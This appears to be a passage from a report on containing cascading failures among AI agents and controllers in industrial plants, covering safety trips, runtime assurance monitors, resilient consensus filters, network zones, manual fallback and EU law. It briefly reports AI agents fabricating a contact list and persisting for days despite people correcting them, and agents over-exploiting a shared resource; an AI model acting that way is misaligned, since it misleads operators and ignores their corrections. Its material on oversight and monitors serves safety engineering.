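The cheapest safeguard is a check between an agent and its equipment. Michael Hoffman of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommends several such checks in a survey report summarised in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Software between the AI and the controller should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap the speed of changes and flag anything outside the normal range. A person should approve changes that affect safety. Control systems already check the numbers that operators enter, so these checks require little new technology.

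In the same survey, 26 per cent of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent. The first figure covers every kind of AI and includes systems that may write only data, so the share that can operate equipment such as valves may be smaller. The second figure is more troubling, because nobody will add a safeguard to a connection they don't know exists.

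These checks also miss dangers that arise from several commands together. In the overflow example, agent A could add at most 80 litres per dose. Its dose of 60 litres passed that check, and B's 50 litres would have passed it too, but together they exceeded the tank's capacity of 100 litres.

A safety instrumented system monitors the process instead of the commands. It usually has its own sensor, simple logic and valve, so it still works when the ordinary controller fails. If a tank reaches 95 litres, for example, the system closes the inlet regardless of which agent opened it.

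The main hidden danger is that the safety valve may have seized months earlier. Nobody notices until a test or an emergency. If such faults occur at a rate λ per year and engineers test the valve every T years, the average probability that it fails when needed is roughly

λT/2

With λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, the probability that the valve fails when needed is 0.01. If the process needs the valve once in 20 years, an accident happens about once in 2,000 years. If a badly trained agent pushes the process to its limit every two years, an accident happens about once in 200 years. A plant can therefore lose most of its safety margin without any change to the safety system, because a new agent triggers that system more often.

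Testing takes up production time, and a faulty safety sensor can stop a healthy plant. If the safety system shares a sensor with the agent, one frozen reading can disable both.

### A verified controller in reserve

Runtime assurance intervenes earlier than a safety trip and is designed to keep the process running. A monitor checks each command from the main controller, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the command would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot fainted in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

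The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. A car heading towards a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed when it is two feet away, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rules, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules.

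The same distinction applies to a tank with a slow valve. Suppose the inlet adds 2 litres a second when fully open and takes six seconds to close at a steady rate. Another 6 litres flow in while it closes. To keep the tank within its 100-litre limit, the backup must start closing the valve by the time the tank holds 94 litres. A tank at 95 litres with the valve fully open is below its limit, but it will overflow whatever the controller does.

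*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a common switching rule called a Simplex filter. The filter predicts the state one step ahead, passes the main controller's command if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise sends the backup's command. With the tank at 93 litres, another second of full flow would bring it to 95, so the backup takes over at once and the level stops at 99.

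This arrangement suits learned controllers because the proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the model of the process. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when the main controller changes, and that the proof gets no harder when that controller becomes more complex. A vendor could therefore retrain a neural network controller every week without affecting the guarantee.

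The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If wear makes the valve take ten seconds to close, 10 more litres flow in after the backup takes over at 94 litres, and the tank overflows. Engineers can allow for such errors by making the safe set smaller, but the backup then interrupts more often and the tank holds less.

The F-16 case is strong evidence that runtime assurance can work outside a laboratory. Most of the other uses that Hobbs and colleagues list are in vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft, and few resemble a chemical plant. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work in that field focuses on local dangers such as collisions and mostly does not address whether a command keeps the wider mission feasible. A plant has the same problem when a boiler stays within its own limits but uses up fuel that the other boilers need.

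### When two safe agents are unsafe together

Some filters slow a process down as it nears a limit instead of switching to a backup. They use a function h that measures the remaining margin, and a common rule for each step is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the largest share of the margin h that one step may use up. For a tank with a limit of 100 litres, h is 100 minus the level, so at 90 litres the margin is 10. With γ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the level may rise by 2 litres to 92. The next step may then add only 1.6 litres. The level can approach 100 but never pass it.

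Now suppose that two agents fill the tank, each with its own filter. Each agent reads a level of 90 litres and calculates that it may add 2. The level rises to 94, which leaves a margin of 6 litres when the rule requires at least 8.

| Step | Level with one agent (litres) | Level with two agents (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 92 | 94 |
| 2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| 3 | 94.9 | 97.8 |

Two agents break the joint rule at every step, but the tank does not overflow as long as both read the correct level. With n agents, the margin after one step is (1 − nγ) times the previous margin, so it is negative if nγ exceeds 1. Six agents would add 12 litres in the first step and take the tank to 102 litres, even though each filter worked as designed.

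A frozen level sensor makes the problem worse. If it keeps showing 90, a single agent adds 2 litres at every step and the level passes the limit on the sixth step, or on the third if two agents are each adding 2 litres.

One remedy is to divide the allowance in advance, so that each of the two agents may add 1 litre. This needs no communication, but it wastes capacity whenever one agent is idle. Another is a single filter at the tank that receives both commands and limits their sum. This lets the agents use the full allowance, but both then depend on the filter and its connection. Hobbs and colleagues take the joint approach in an example where two aircraft must stay 30 metres apart and the rule uses both their positions.

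The joint filter requires someone to know which agents share a limit. This is easy for a tank with two inlets but much harder for plants that share a steam main or a power line and belong to different companies.

### Tests of plausibility and independent sensors

Limits on commands do little against a wrong message that leads to a permissible command. A receiving agent can run simple tests on a message before using it:

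- **Range:** a cylinder head cannot take minus 3 minutes to machine.
- **Change:** steam demand rarely jumps by half within a minute.
- **Variation:** a flow meter that sends exactly 160 for an hour is probably frozen, because real flow fluctuates.
- **Balance:** over a day, the steam that leaves a boiler should roughly match what the plants receive.
- **History:** a machine that bids 6 minutes but took 12 on its last ten jobs has probably bid too low.

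The tests need only a few lines of code, and the history test would have caught the worn milling tool in the earlier delivery example. But every threshold is a compromise. One loose enough to accept true reports of unusual events, which are often the reports that matter most, may also accept readings from a sensor that drifts by half a degree a week.

A second sensor can reveal drift in the first if it measures the same quantity in another way. With two sensors, the controller can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle value and ignore one bad reading. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. Three identical sensors in one dirty pipe will be wrong together far more often, because the same deposit can affect them all.

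Language-model agents need a different kind of check, such as the claim filter that Xie and colleagues tested, because their messages contain free text.

### Agreement despite a faulty agent

Agents that average their estimates can protect themselves without finding out who is wrong. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a filter called W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. The designer chooses F, the number of faulty agents to tolerate. In every round, each working agent does the following:

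1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest among the values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

In the steam network, three agents start at 98, 100 and 102 tonnes, and the fourth has a meter stuck at 160. With F = 1 and equal weights, the first round gives:

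| Agent's value | Values it drops | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 160 | 98, 100, 102 | 100 |
| 100 | 98, 160 | 100, 102 | 101 |
| 102 | 98, 160 | 100, 102 | 101 |

The three agents then settle at 101 tonnes, one tonne above the average of their correct readings. Without the filter, they would have reached about 157 tonnes after ten rounds.

The filter works only if the agents have enough direct links. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that, with at most F faulty agents in a fixed network, the working agents are certain to agree on a value within their original range if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. To check this for F = 1, an engineer takes every possible pair of separate, non-empty groups of agents. For each pair, at least one of these statements must be true:

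- Every agent in one group receives values from at least two agents outside that group.
- Every agent in the other group does.
- At least two agents, counted across both groups, receive values from at least two agents outside their own group.

For other values of F, "two" becomes F + 1. The theorem assumes that a faulty agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, as one with a frozen meter would. The paper calls such an agent malicious even if no one has attacked it.

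If every agent receives every other agent's value, the condition is that there are at least 2F + 1 agents. The four steam agents can therefore tolerate one fault but not two. If a second meter also sticks at 160, the agent at 98 drops only one of the two wrong values and averages the other with 98 and 100, which gives 119.

Agents in a well-connected network can still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, with F set to 2. Each agent hears from the other three in its group and two in the opposite group. If one group starts at 90 and the other at 110, every agent treats both outside values as extreme and drops them. No agent ever changes its estimate, even though none is faulty. Two factory sites with many internal links and few between them could fail to agree for the same reason.

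Older methods could reach agreement in that network with two faulty agents. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022), these methods work whenever the number of faulty agents is less than half the network's connectivity and less than a third of all agents. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network, which here is five. But the older methods take more computation and often require agents to know about distant parts of the network. The survey describes the stricter condition as a tradeoff for a method that is practical to compute.

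Checking the condition is also hard. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, note that no efficient method exists for an arbitrary network. They propose building networks with robustness that is known in advance. One such network is a ring in which each agent listens to the k agents before it. By their results, k = 5 is enough to tolerate one fault, however large the ring. Thirty agents would then send 150 values per round, compared with 870 if every agent sent to every other. For robot teams, *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) offers another sufficient condition that takes less computation to check and depends only on the smallest number of neighbours any working agent has.

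LeBlanc and colleagues show that a network that tolerates one fault will still do so after a new agent joins, if the new agent listens to any three existing agents. A company could start with four fully linked plants and add others one at a time, each with incoming links from three existing plants.

The evidence for W-MSR consists of proofs and simulations. In one simulation with 14 agents, one bad agent pushed the others' values outside their original range when they used ordinary averaging, but not when they used W-MSR. When LeBlanc and colleagues randomly removed about half the links in nine of every ten rounds, the agents still reached agreement, but more slowly.

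A successful filter still leaves room for error. A faulty agent in that simulation could steer the group to any value within the original range, which is a minor problem if the correct readings run from 98 to 102 but a serious one if they run from 60 to 140. The filter also discards the right answer when only one agent has noticed a sudden change. It doesn't help with a false bid in an auction either, because each machine's bid describes only that machine and can't be used to check another's.

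### Network zones

A wrong value that passes every check can do less harm if fewer agents receive it. Engineers divide industrial networks into zones and connect the zones through controlled links called conduits. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains that only explicitly allowed communication passes between zones. If nobody has allowed the AI inside a controller to send data out of its zone, the network blocks that data.

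The best evidence for zones concerns intruders. The SANS Institute, summarizing a 2026 report by the OT security company Dragos, writes that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in flat networks, while similar intrusions were slower and easier to manage in well-structured ones. Dragos sells security products, but the finding is plausible because an intruder has to find a way through each barrier.

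A legitimate agent can send a faulty decision to another zone through an approved conduit. The forecast of 110 litres that caused the tank to overflow would have travelled this way, in the approved format. Zones block unapproved messages, so they protect much better against unexpected connections than against wrong numbers in expected messages.

AI services can also bypass the zones shown on a plant's drawings. Hoffman's survey found that most of the AI deployments with write access used a cloud connection. Such a system typically involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and nobody documents whether the combined system can send commands to the plant.

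*Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) applies similar separation to language-model agents that look for security weaknesses in a simulated group of small nuclear reactors. The specialist agents communicate only through a supervisor agent and a set of fixed rules, and people take part in decisions that affect the system. This prevents one specialist from misleading another unobserved, but an error by the supervisor can still reach them all, as it did in Xie's star-shaped teams. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues also acknowledge that layered separation makes a plant more rigid and slower to adapt.

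### Buffers, rate limits and staggered reactions

A stock of parts temporarily reduces one plant's dependence on another. Suppose the machining plant uses 100 castings a day and keeps 40 in reserve. If the foundry delivers only 90 a day, the reserve lasts four days. If deliveries stop, it lasts less than ten hours.

In a loop of plants, one well-placed buffer may be enough to stop a shortage from growing. The three plants in the earlier ring each amplified a shortage by a factor of 1.1, so a deviation grew by 33 per cent on every lap. If a buffer at one plant lowers its factor to 0.8, the factor for a full lap becomes 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.968, and deviations slowly shrink. They start to grow again once the buffer is empty. Holding stock also costs money. It can hide a fault until little time is left to repair it, so the plant needs an alarm on how fast the stock is falling as well as on how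 much is left.

Rate limits give operators time to catch a faulty decision without the need to hold stock. If the steam agents' false estimate leads them to raise a boiler's output from 100 to 157 tonnes an hour, a cap of 2 tonnes an hour per minute spreads the change over nearly half an hour. An operator could notice the trend and check the meters. A sudden rise in output could also trip the boiler, one of the dangers Hoffman describes. But the cap would delay the response to a genuine rise in demand just as long, and emergency shutdowns must be exempt.

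Staggering responses helps when many machines would otherwise react at the same moment. If the data centres in Virginia had disconnected their 1,260 MW of load evenly over five minutes, the grid would have lost about 4 MW per second, and generators could have adjusted their output to match. A random delay at each site achieves this without any communication. Such delays are suitable only where waiting is safe, for instance while a battery carries the load, and not for a relay that protects a cable from melting.

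Random choices may calm negotiating agents too, as the regulator in Jimenez's emulated factory appeared to do by blocking some of the switches.

### Different models for the same job

Two boilers with identical controllers can fail together on the first freezing morning. Suppose a controller has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, and compare two copies of one controller with two independently developed ones:

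| | Two copies | Two different controllers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one boiler fails | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both boilers fail | 1% | 0.01% |

Using different controllers almost doubles the chance of losing one boiler but makes losing both a hundred times less likely. This is worthwhile if one boiler can keep the plant warm, but not if the process needs both.

The plant also has to pay for two sets of tests, spare parts and training. The benefit shrinks if both vendors used the same simulator or language model.

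### Isolation and simpler automation

If a failure is already spreading, operators can cut off the plant where it started, replace its agents with simpler automation, or run it by hand.

Isolating a plant protects its neighbours from further wrong messages, but it also stops whatever the plant was supplying. When data centres disconnected in Virginia and generators disconnected in Spain, the disconnections caused further disturbances. Operators therefore need to plan how to cut off messages and physical supplies separately. For instance, they might stop using the fourth plant's demand estimate but still send it steam. Each agent also needs a safe substitute for a missing message, such as yesterday's value or a fixed schedule.

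Unlike a trip or a filter, isolation requires operators to know which plant to cut off. If they guess wrong, they disconnect a healthy plant and leave the faulty one connected. They can avoid guessing by cutting every link, but each plant then has to run without the others.

A simpler controller is often the best substitute for an agent. Dosing agents A and B could return to a fixed dose of 40 litres each, which would waste some material but could not overflow an empty tank. The fallback must not depend on whatever failed, which was the flaw in Toyota's backup. A fixed controller on its own PLC is safer than an older version of the agent on the same computer.

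### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation is the last resort, and many organisations don't know whether they could sustain it. In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners, only 15 per cent said their critical processes could continue safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent did not know. These figures come from Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026).

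If all 696 answered the question, the sampling error on the 15 per cent would be less than three percentage points. Who answered matters more, because a security analyst may not know what the operators can do. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) calls them IT and security professionals. Even if they were security staff, the large share of "don't know" answers is a bad sign, because an organisation that had rehearsed manual operation would probably have told them.

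Security leaders were much more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running through a complete failure of office IT. Of these, 38 per cent expected to run indefinitely on separated control systems, and 62 per cent for a time on manual controls. SANS warns that this sample was smaller. The question also described a less severe failure, since a plant can lose its office IT and keep its central control system.

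More organisations have a plan for reduced or manual operation than can carry it out for days. In a 2023 survey by the SANS Institute, 56 per cent had a documented and rehearsed plan for operating this way during a cyber incident. The 2023 and 2026 surveys used different questions, so the gap between their results is not evidence of a decline. Being able to operate this way for 48 hours is not always enough, because the longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

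Manual skill also fades when agents do the daily work. In the 2026 survey, 68 per cent of organisations reported that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response or create a severe risk. Leaders required plant managers, engineers and operators to attend 58 per cent of exercises, compared with 83 per cent for office IT security staff.

Practice seems to help. Among organisations that test their plans every year and fully include control systems in them, 46 per cent expected to restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. The previous year's survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), found that organisations rated their own readiness as strong nearly 1.7 times as often if frontline technicians took part in their exercises. Both results are self-assessments, and well-run companies may practise more and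 also prepare better in other ways. But a plant can test the claim cheaply by running one unit by hand for a shift and recording what goes wrong.

### Which safeguards need an explanation

Most of these safeguards can act before anyone understands the fault. Returning to normal is different, because the cause may still be there.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the process is back in the safe set, from latched systems, which keep the backup in control until a specified condition is met. In the F-16, an unlatched system could have handed the jet back to a pilot who was still unconscious. In the steam network, it would hand the boiler back to agents whose target is still 157 tonnes, and the backup would soon have to step in again.

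Unlatched release is reasonable for brief disturbances, such as a gust of wind or one corrupted message. For a lasting fault, the release condition has to include evidence about the cause. A simple compromise is to let the filter release control automatically up to twice an hour, then latch until an engineer has investigated.

| Safeguard | What it needs in order to act | What people need to know before normal operation |
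|---|---|---|
| Safety trip | One measurement and a limit | Why the process reached the limit and whether it will again |
| Runtime assurance | The current state and a model | Nothing after a brief disturbance; the cause if interventions repeat |
| W-MSR filter | The neighbours' values | Which agent is faulty, so that engineers can repair it |
| Buffer or rate limit | Nothing beyond its settings | Why the stock is falling or the agent wants such a large change |
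| Isolation | The right plant or message to cut | What went wrong, and which promises and shared values are out of date |
| Manual operation | Readings that operators can trust | Whether the agent would make the same decision again |

W-MSR can make a fault easy to ignore because, as Usevitch and Panagou note, the agents never have to identify the faulty one. Production continues, so the stuck meter may go unrepaired, leaving the network unable to tolerate a second fault. If each of the other three meters has a 2 per cent chance of sticking in any month, the chance that at least one of them sticks is 6 per cent within a month and 52 per cent within a year. The filter should therefore report any agent whose values the others repeatedly drop.

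Restarting also reconnects plants whose information may have diverged during isolation. Neighbouring plants may still have commitments from before the fault, and their agents may all try to refill their buffers at once. Engineers can reconnect one plant at a time, start with low rate limits, and wait at each stage until stocks and shared estimates stabilise.

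## Official guidance, standards and law for critical infrastructure

Most of the safeguards described above are voluntary. Government agencies recommend many of them, and from December 2027 EU law will require logs and human oversight for some AI in critical infrastructure. That law mainly covers AI meant to keep people or property safe, but many of the agents that could spread a faulty decision between plants have other purposes, such as saving steam or scheduling deliveries.

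### Joint advice on AI in operational technology

The main official advice on AI in plants is the joint guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. The agencies warn that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure because it couples actions more tightly. The overflowing tank illustrates the mechanism, which the agencies do not explain. Someone might have questioned the forecast of 110 litres if a clerk had phoned it in, but when one agent sends the number straight to another, the wrong dose can follow within seconds.

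They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models can fabricate plausible answers. A language model may still recommend maintenance dates under this advice, but scheduling maintenance can easily become a safety decision. For example, if a model postpones the yearly test of a safety valve by a year, the average probability that the valve fails when needed doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent at the fault rate used earlier.

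The agencies want people to keep control at defined points, and their advice depends on what the AI does:

- If it only makes recommendations, these should go through the plant's existing process for approving changes.
- If it controls equipment, operators should limit how far it can act without a person, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices.
- If it rewrites control logic, a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state should trigger a human decision.

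In the steam network, for example, the boiler's agent could be allowed to set any output up to 115 tonnes without approval. The false estimate would have exceeded that limit in the second round of averaging, which would have given the operator a chance to stop it. But the operator would have needed some reason to doubt the estimate.

CISA also asks operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 200 machines a day, and a real fault begins on one of them every ten days. The model detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks on healthy machines. Over ten days it makes 2,000 checks and produces, on average, about 20 false alarms and 0.95 true ones. Fewer than one alarm in twenty is real, so operators will soon learn to ignore the alarms, even though the model detects most faults.

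The agencies advise operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to log inputs and outputs. They also advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The list of dependent components is particularly useful for containment because it shows whom to warn when an agent goes wrong. The sample audit trail calls for all operating data but names only timestamps, inputs and outputs, not the sender of each input or the software version.

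The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the control network. For data that goes on to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that people can audit. This arrangement suits an AI that only advises, because its recommendations come back through a person. It cannot work for agents that send commands to equipment, like those at Aramco's gas plant, so a company that wants direct AI control has to give up some of this protection.

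Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA advises setting the performance threshold for this switch in advance and including the AI's new failure modes in the plant's safety and emergency procedures. Operators should negotiate the right to turn off AI features in the equipment they buy, and vendors should tell them about any sign that a product can give improper advice. No comparable arrangement exists for a neighbouring plant that relies on the same product's output.

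The agencies are least certain about explanations. They list poor explainability as a cause of longer recovery times and encourage operators to ask for a clear account of how an AI system reached its outputs. But they call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for OT, since these tools mainly help developers understand their models. Their caution is consistent with the mixed results of the control-room experiments. A plant could follow all the advice and still have explanations that its operators cannot use.

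The agencies state that following the document is voluntary. Parts of it could still become binding if customers or insurers write them into contracts.

### Guidance on agents and zero trust

More specific advice on agents followed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian government, lists a framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator; *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners; and a top-ten list of security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The institute treats all of them as guidance for single agents, and as a base that rules for groups of agents have to build on.

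OWASP's list comes closest to addressing failure propagation, because one of its ten categories is "Cascading Failures". The category covers a fault that spreads from agent to agent and grows into a wider failure, whether the fault began as an attack, a fabricated answer or a corrupted tool. A frozen meter that misleads four plants would fit well, because the category concerns the spread rather than the original defect. But the category belongs to a list of risks for software in general, and it does not give a plant operator a limit to set or a test to pass.

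Security agencies and vendors have also brought zero trust from office IT to plants. Under zero trust, a system checks the sender's identity and permission for every request, even one from inside the network. In an example from the institute's report, a purchasing agent has permission to spend $20,000, and its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its permission only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A dosing agent could make the same mistake if an engineer lowered its maximum dose halfway through a batch.

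Zero trust is harder to apply in a plant than in an office. Many older controllers cannot verify who sent a command, and each check adds a delay that a fast control loop may not tolerate. Even a perfect check would accept the frozen meter's readings, because the meter is a genuine device with permission to report. A plant therefore also needs the plausibility tests described earlier.

### One company, a supply network and the open internet

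The *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* framework sorts deployments into three tiers by the rules that bind every agent. The plant examples in the table do not come from the institute.

| Tier | Plant example | Who can stop every agent? | Where are the records after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Scheduling, milling and quality agents in one factory | The company | In the company's own systems |
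| Federated governance | Agents of a foundry, a machining plant, a truck company and an engine plant that have agreed on common rules | Nobody; each company can stop its own | Split between the companies |
| Open environment | An agent that buys spare parts or uses software tools from unknown suppliers online | Nobody | Possibly with an owner whom nobody can identify |

A company that owns all the agents can apply nearly every safeguard itself. The institute's recommendations include deliberately corrupting or delaying messages between agents and measuring whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it.

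It also suggests limiting how much work each human reviewer receives. A supervisor who needs two minutes per approval can handle 30 an hour. Three agents that each request 15 approvals an hour produce 45, so after an eight-hour shift 120 requests are waiting, or four hours' work. The company then has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, because otherwise people will start approving requests without reading them.

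Using models from several vendors does not reliably prevent shared errors. The institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. It also describes a public experiment in 2025 in which four agents running on models from different companies were organising an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts, another created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Labelling each shared file with its author and the evidence for its contents would make the error easier to find.

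In a supply network, the companies have to agree on such measures. For example, the machining plant's agent may report a lot as "ready at 10:00" to indicate that the last part has left the machine, while the truck company's agent interprets the message to mean that the lot is packed and on the loading dock. A common message format does not solve this, because both agents use the right field. The companies also need a shared definition of "ready", and the institute recommends joint tests to find such differences before they cause a missed delivery.

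To trace a failure across the network, the companies need identities that all of them can verify and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The institute proposes that each company sign its own agents' records. A signature shows that the company stands by the record, but does not prove that the recorded event happened. If the forecasting agent's owner signs a demand of 110 litres, it cannot later claim that the figure was 80, but the signature does not show that the meter was wrong.

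Agents can also harm one another without exchanging messages, through a reservoir, power line or steam main they share. The institute cites a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared renewable resources such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. The institute argues that voluntary restraint fails here because agents that hold back lose out to the others, so the common rules must include enforceable quotas or automatic limits. The same reasoning applies to conventional automation, such as the data centres that shared a grid in Virginia.

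The open internet is the easiest tier to deal with for agents that control equipment, because a plant can keep those agents off it. The institute stresses that a company enters a tier by choosing how to deploy its agents, not because the agents have become more capable. If a company does use agents on the open internet, the institute advises it to treat every outside agent as untrustworthy and keep its own agents' tasks narrow. No organization issues identities that everyone accepts, and nobody can halt a failure that spreads across many platforms.

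A company can also leave the first tier without noticing. An agent built to deal with a supplier's sales staff may end up negotiating with the supplier's own agent. It may also follow a link to an outside tool that nobody in the company has checked, unless the company limits it to a list of permitted connections.

The framework is a sound way to find out who can act, but little evidence from industrial plants supports it. The institute consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies rarely connect several agents by design. The report covers only language-model agents, not learned controllers. It makes no policy recommendations, and leaves lawmakers to decide what to do about the gaps that it finds no company can close alone.

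### Which plant agents EU law treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" AI. Point 2 of its Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act is a system that monitors water pressure. Car factories and chemical works are not listed, even if their processes are dangerous, so AI used there can count as high-risk only by another route, chiefly through rules on products such as machines.

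The term "safety component" decides most cases, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, narrows it. According to the explanatory recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or user assistance do not have one. For a hypothetical district heating company, the results would probably be as follows:

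| Agent | Purpose stated by its provider | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a valve before the pressure becomes dangerous | Prevent injury and damage | Yes |
| Forecasts demand and sets the boilers' output | Save fuel | No |
| Schedules maintenance | Reduce costs | No, unless its purpose includes keeping safety equipment working |

The demand agent is the one that a frozen meter would mislead, and its error could reach every plant on the network. The rule leaves it out because it classifies agents by their purpose, even though the damage from a cascade depends on what they are connected to. The exclusion is reasonable in some respects, since a separate safety system should stop the boiler before anyone is hurt, and strict duties for all optimising software would be very expensive. But as the steam example showed, a boiler can make far too much steam without crossing a safety limit.

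The 2024 definition also included components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose, but the recitals cover this alternative in much less detail than intended purpose. A boiler agent sold to save fuel is therefore harder to classify than the list of exclusions suggests if its failure could burst a pipe. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification.

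The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), also delay the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk AI embedded in products now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Under the 2024 Act, systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, so some older controllers could stay outside the rules for many years.

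### Logs, oversight and explanations under the AI Act

Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act contain the duties that matter most for tracing and explaining decisions. Orrick's opening summary of the 2026 amendments covers dates, new bans, data for detecting bias and enforcement powers, but mentions no change to these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

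Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match, but has no such list for infrastructure. A provider could therefore comply without recording everything an investigator would want, such as which company's agent sent an input.

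Related articles require providers and deployers (the companies that use the system) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for slow or seasonal faults. If two boilers malfunction on the first freezing morning in December, engineers will want to compare the records with those from the previous winter, which the company could lawfully have deleted by then.

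Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's limits, its known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. A warning that a controller was never trained on feedwater below 5 °C would belong in these instructions.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risk and autonomy. People can oversee a system that acts within milliseconds only by setting limits beforehand and reviewing its decisions afterwards.

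Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company's decision is based on high-risk AI and significantly affects them, but it excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. A household that loses its heating because of an AI safety component therefore cannot use Article 86 to demand the reason. Lawmakers may have wanted to keep details of critical systems confidential or thought that such systems seldom make decisions about individuals. The exclusion does not affect the information that Article 13 guarantees to the operator.

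The Act only partly covers interactions between agents. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. The technical documentation must also describe how a system interacts with other hardware and software, including other AI systems. These duties apply to one provider's system at a time. If a demand forecast from another company's agent misleads a high-risk pressure controller, the controller's log may include the forecast. But the agent that produced it is probably not high-risk, so its owner may have no duty under the Act to keep the records needed to trace the error further.

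Incident reports have a similar weakness. The Act requires providers to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure to the authorities within two days. The blackout in Spain and Portugal was serious, but operators reversed it within 16 hours, so a similar failure caused by AI may not meet that definition unless it also caused deaths or serious damage. Even if a report is required, it goes to an authority and not to the neighbouring plants that may still rely on the faulty agent.

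### Machinery

For factories, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is often more relevant than Annex III of the AI Act. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines and their safety components, including those that use machine learning. An outside body must assess software with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. A machine with such behaviour must not act outside its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

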